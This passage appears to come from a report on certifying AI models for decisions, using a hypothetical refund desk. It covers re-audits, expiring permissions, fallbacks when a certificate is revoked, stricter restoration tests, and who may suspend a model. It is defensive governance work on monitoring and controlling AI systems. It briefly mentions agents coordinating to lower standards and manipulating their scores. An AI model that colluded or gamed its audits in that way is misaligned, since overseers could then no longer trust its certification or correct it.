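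1. Both agents receive the same events and say for each whether the term applies, doesn't apply, or neither. A public ledger records every answer.
2. The auditor counts the events on which both agents took a side, $k$, and the contradictions among them, $c$.
3. The term enters the certified vocabulary if the Wilson upper bound on the contradiction rate is at most a threshold $\tau$, and if $k$ is a large enough share of the events on which at least one agent took a side.
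4. At set intervals, the auditor repeats the test on recent events and removes any term that fails either condition.
5. To restore a term, the agent with fewer definite answers on record adopts the other's usage. The term then has to pass a test on new events.

The agents may use only certified terms in decisions that matter. The share in step 3 stops an agent from earning a certificate by taking a side only in easy cases.

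Schoenegger and colleagues simulated two agents with six colour terms, a threshold of 5% and random noise in the answers. In round 10 of 50, they changed how one agent used a term. With the certified list frozen, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With re-audits, the protocol removed the drifted term and disagreement returned to about 2%, but the average vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Restoration raised the average to 4.0.

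The 4.6% average was still below the 5% threshold, so a single limit on the average could have left the drifted term in use. The separate test for each term detected it. This is good support for revoking individual slices at the refund desk. A fault in event requests can be serious long before it moves the overall rate past 3%, and the student can still decide the other requests after that slice is removed.

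Because the burden of proof is strict, a re-audit with too few comparisons can remove a sound term. The protocol removes a term when the evidence no longer shows that it is below the threshold, and even a record without contradictions needs 52 comparisons to pass at 5%. In the simulation, when the two agents had identical policies and differed only by noise, an average of 3.8 of the six terms earned a certificate.

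Schoenegger and colleagues also tried certification on two versions of a three-billion-parameter language model they had trained to moderate content differently. Two of six terms passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. They measured disagreement on 50 events, so the lower figure represents at most two or three contradictions. They tested removal and restoration only in the simulation.

Restoration is simpler for the shop in one respect, because the shop has already chosen its teacher as the reference. Two agents of equal standing have to settle whose usage prevails, and the protocol favours the one with the longer record, which may not be the better one.

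### Permission that runs out

Removal by re-audit depends on somebody carrying out the re-audit. Several proposals from 2026 make the permission lapse by itself. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, gives each AI agent a spending limit that depends on its scores in three tests of robustness, with the lowest score deciding the limit. A score $\hat R$ then shrinks with the time $t$ since the test:

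$$R_{\text{eff}}=e^{-\lambda t}\hat R$$

When the reduced score falls below the threshold $\theta$ for its level, the agent drops to a lower limit or takes the test again. Solving for the time gives

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\hat R}{\theta}$$

so the decay amounts to an expiry date that comes later for agents with better scores. If the shop chose $\lambda$ so that 98% agreement reached the 97% limit after 90 days, a student with 99% agreement would have 179 days. Baxi describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential does the reverse and falls fastest at the start. A more basic weakness is that the formula contains no evidence. It lowers the score of a student whose agreement is steady, and may barely lower that of a student that a new release broke yesterday.

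Random spot audits are meant to catch such sudden failures. In each period, an agent is audited with probability $1-e^{-\mu s}$, where $s$ is the time since its last audit and $\mu$ is larger for agents with higher limits. With a period of a day and $\mu=0.1$, the chance is 10% one day after the last audit and 50% after seven days without one, and the agent has a 94% chance of at least one audit within the week. An agent that fails an audit drops at once to the level its new scores allow. Any change to its weights also cancels the certificate. Baxi offers proofs about this scheme under idealised assumptions and says the scheme still needs a simulation or a pilot.

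Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, combine a fixed validity period with a list of changes that end the permission early. The list includes a new area of use, actions with more serious consequences, the removal of an important safeguard, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. The list is machine-readable, so software can check each release against it automatically. They also want to distinguish changes that void the whole profile from those that need a partial retest and those that don't matter. In a footnote, they suggest reversing the default, so that a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence.

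Under the paper's rules for shared parts, if a bank builds many agents on one platform and the platform's own profile becomes void, every agent profile that relies on it also becomes void. The shop would need the same rule if several students received their input from one piece of software. The paper is a working draft that describes a design and reports no trial of whether its expiry rules catch failing agents.

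A strict list makes routine retraining burdensome, and medical regulation offers a way to reduce that burden. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application for each. The refund shop could likewise agree in advance on a monthly retraining with fixed data sources and a fixed test. Each new student would still have to pass the test, but nobody would have to renegotiate the procedure.

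Outsiders may also go on trusting a certificate after its issuer has withdrawn it, a problem that public records address. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes signed certificates that a hospital, insurer or regulator could look up before relying on a system. An authority would suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, a tightening of the rules, or the discovery that the original evidence was wrong, and would publish the event in a log that nobody can edit undetected. No experiment supports the proposal. Saparning expects a system that drifts out of compliance to lose its permission automatically, but the log only publishes decisions that somebody has already made, and those decisions still depend on measurements like the shop's audits.

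Of these mechanisms, only removal by re-audit has any supporting evidence, and that evidence comes from a simulation. The mechanisms suit different failures, and the refund desk can use several at once. Its daily audits measure the disagreement rate better than any decay formula could predict it. The list of changes takes effect before the first bad decision. An expiry date prompts a review of what the audits take for granted, such as the cost weights and the comparison rule, which nobody may have reconsidered for a year. Article 44 of the EU's AI Act limits certificates that independent assessment bodies issue for high-risk systems to five years for AI covered by EU product-safety law and four years for listed uses such as remote biometric identification. Renewal requires a reassessment. Those periods are far too long to be the main protection for a model that changes monthly.

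### Who decides the other 160,000 requests

If the shop withdraws the whole certificate, the teacher handles 40,000 requests a day and the other 160,000 have no decision-maker. The shop can compare its options using the invented weights from its comparison rule, which are one for a needless referral, five for a wrong refusal and ten for a wrong approval. The table compares several ways to handle the 160,000 requests. It assumes that the teacher would approve 80% of the requests, refuse 12% and refer 8% to a person, and that the failing student disagrees with the teacher 5% of the time.

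| Treatment of the 160,000 requests | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Failing student, mostly needless referrals | 14,800 units |
| Failing student, mostly wrong approvals | 58,000 units |
| Refer everything to people | 147,200 units |
| Approve everything | 268,800 units |
| Refuse everything | 678,400 units |

Refusing requests is cautious in some systems, such as a safety classifier that can block a doubtful exchange with little harm, but it is the worst choice at a refund desk, where most requests are justified. Referring them all to people is better, but at three minutes each, that would take 8,000 hours a day, or a thousand full-time employees.

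Even the failing student costs less than any of these blanket rules. If its disagreements with the teacher are mostly wrong approvals, they would have to reach about 13% of cases before referring every case cost less. These figures assume the teacher's decisions are correct, but a shop without a good fallback will still have strong reasons to keep using a failing student even if the certificate doesn't allow it. It should therefore arrange the fallback before it issues the certificate.

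The fallback that needs the fewest teacher runs is usually to revoke the certificate only for the worst slices. The teacher also has to audit what the student still decides, so heightened checking leaves fewer runs for the revoked slices. If the teacher audits 1% of the student's decisions, it can take over about 38,400 requests a day. If it audits 10%, it can take over about 22,200.

In the summer of cancelled concerts, when event requests make up 20% of the traffic, the shop can revoke the certificate for those 40,000 requests and send 38,400 to the teacher and 1,600 to people. The student keeps the ordinary purchases, and its disagreement rate falls to 1.5%. But if a bad release raises disagreement to 5% on every kind of request, revoking the certificate for one kind leaves the rate at 5% on the others.

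Removing the slice with the worst audit results also makes the others look better than they are. Suppose the student's true disagreement rate is 3.2% in each of ten equal slices, and the shop has 200 audits from each. The slice with the most disagreements will typically look about 2 points worse than average by chance. The other nine will then have a measured rate of about 3.0%, although their true rate is still 3.2%. The shop should therefore test the remaining scope on audits it collects after choosing which slice to remove.

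Queueing works for short interruptions. In a six-hour suspension, 50,000 requests arrive, the teacher decides 10,000 and 40,000 wait. If a broken database caused the suspension, the student can clear the queue soon after being restored, and customers have lost part of a day. If the shop needs three days to retrain the student, 480,000 requests will be waiting. A teacher that also has to keep up its normal audits would need almost two weeks to clear them, so the queue is useful only if a sound student comes back to process it.

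Holding a payment for a few hours is the kind of fallback that Hsu and colleagues ask of the most autonomous agents. They sort agents by who takes over when the agent can't continue. If a person approves every material action, that person is already present. If the agent works alone and asks for help when unsure, they see the risk in the handover. If it acts without any approval at the time, it must fall back on its own to a safe state that its operator has defined and tested. The shop should therefore rehearse using its queue before it needs one, including the messages that tell customers to expect a delay.

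An earlier student is the only fallback that can take all 160,000 requests at once. It helps if the fault lies in the new student, but may be useless if the teacher or the traffic has changed. The shop can check this without running the teacher again by running the earlier student on requests the teacher has already audited. Suppose the present student disagreed with the teacher on 100 of the latest 2,000 requests. The earlier student disagrees on only 20 of those 100, but also on 25 of the other 1,900, for a total of 45 disagreements, or 2.25%. This is within the limit of 47 disagreements for showing that the rate is below 3%.

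Experiments with image classifiers support this kind of direct comparison. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed model with an alternative that raised accuracy on some batches of images and lowered it on others. Using the alternative on every batch lowered accuracy by 5.80 percentage points. When they obtained the correct labels for three images per batch and switched only if the alternative made fewer errors on them, accuracy rose by 2.26 points. They chose the images on which the two models' predictions differed most, and choosing images at random gave a smaller gain. Three labels per batch would be far too few to certify a refund student, but the experiment shows that a replacement can do harm if nobody checks it on current inputs.

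The best preparation for a revocation is to keep the earlier student ready. Each day the shop can run it on the 2,000 requests that the teacher already audits. This takes no extra teacher runs and very little computing, and it means the shop will have weeks of recent results for the replacement when a revocation happens.

### Earning the certificate back

Like any candidate, a retrained student has to pass a new test on data that neither it nor its developers have seen. Suspending a slice makes this test easier to run. While the teacher decides the event requests, the retrained student can receive the same requests without acting on them, and the shop can compare its decisions with the teacher's. This provides up to 38,400 comparisons a day on the slice the shop wants to restore.

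The new test should use a stricter limit than the one that ended the old certificate. A student with a true rate of 2.9% can pass a large enough test against 3%, and a rise of just over a tenth of a point then puts it over the limit again. The same late return would be accepted on Monday, refused on Wednesday and accepted again on Friday. Requiring a rate shown to be below 2.5% leaves half a point of room, which would be enough if event requests grew from 5% to 10% of the traffic.

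Factories use a similar gap, so a supplier can lose normal inspection faster than it can regain it. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, inspectors switch from normal to tightened inspection when two batches fail within five consecutive batches. They return to normal only after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspectors stop accepting batches under the standard until the supplier has improved the process.

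The shop needs to count repeated attempts, just as it needs to count rival candidates, because a student that should fail will eventually pass by luck. It doesn't know in advance how many attempts it will need, so it can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first, half of that for the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. To give a student with a true rate of 2% a 90% chance of passing against the 2.5% limit on that rate, the shop needs about 9,400 comparisons for the first attempt, 11,200 for the second and 13,000 for the third. Each failure makes the next test longer, which discourages developers from submitting small variations in the hope of a lucky result.

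*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) develops rules of this kind for systems that propose changes to their own monitoring requirements. For example, a hospital may require a nurse to respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set time. An AI model may suggest a revised requirement, but a separate program decides whether to adopt it, using only events that occur after the revision has been selected. Each requirement in force allows one such attempt to replace it. The scheme limits the chance of ever adopting a revision that the evidence doesn't support, however long the system runs.

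A good average can hide failures in the cases that matter most, so Lanotte requires a second test on a set of protected cases that the designer fixes beforehand. The same problem arises at the refund desk. If a retrained student disagrees with its teacher on 0.8% of ordinary requests and 30% of event requests, and event requests are back to 5% of traffic, the overall disagreement rate is 2.3%. The student could pass the general test and still be useless for the event requests that led to the revocation. The restoration test should therefore cover event requests separately, with enough extra audits of them to give a clear result.

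Lanotte also keeps each case under the version of the rule that applied when it began, even if the rule changes before the outcome is known. For the shop, a late audit counts for or against the student that made the audited decision. Otherwise a newly restored student could start with its predecessor's disagreements counted against it.

The restored student still gets the week of extra audits that follows any new release, because the statistical bound covers only the test period. Lanotte has the same reservation, and applies the result to later events only under the added assumption that conditions stay stable. A repair that changed nothing can also pass a small test, as happened with some of the repaired safety classifiers.

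### Who may revoke

Each suspension takes up the refund shop's staff time and delays its customers, while a failing student harms customers as well as the shop. A manager whose bonus depends on quick refunds will be tempted to wait for another day of data before suspending. The software should therefore suspend a slice automatically when the running test triggers an alarm, and that manager should not be able to lift the suspension.

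Handing the decision to an outside certifier doesn't guarantee a better one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It claimed to verify the policies but often didn't check them, and one analysis found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work, but leave open the question of when to revoke an AI agent's certificate.

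Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each withdraw permission, so that no single body could protect a failing system. But this also means that one mistaken or overcautious body can stop a sound system. Baxi finds a weakness in each arrangement it considers for setting the thresholds. Powerful firms may capture a central authority, a group of agents may coordinate to vote for lower standards, and a formula based on current scores gives everyone a reason to manipulate them.

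Under Article 44 of the AI Act, the assessment body that issued a certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give its reasons, and the provider can appeal. Proportion also matters at a refund desk, because an outsider who loses nothing by stopping the student may overlook the 160,000 customers who would have to wait.

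A workable division of authority makes the student easier to stop than to restart. Anyone on duty at the shop may suspend a slice for up to 24 hours. Only the team that runs the certification tests may revoke or restore a certificate, and that team doesn't report to the head of refunds or the developers who trained the student. The shop records every change of status in a log that its insurer can read. It pays for the fallback from a central budget, so that the refund manager doesn't lose money by reporting a fault.
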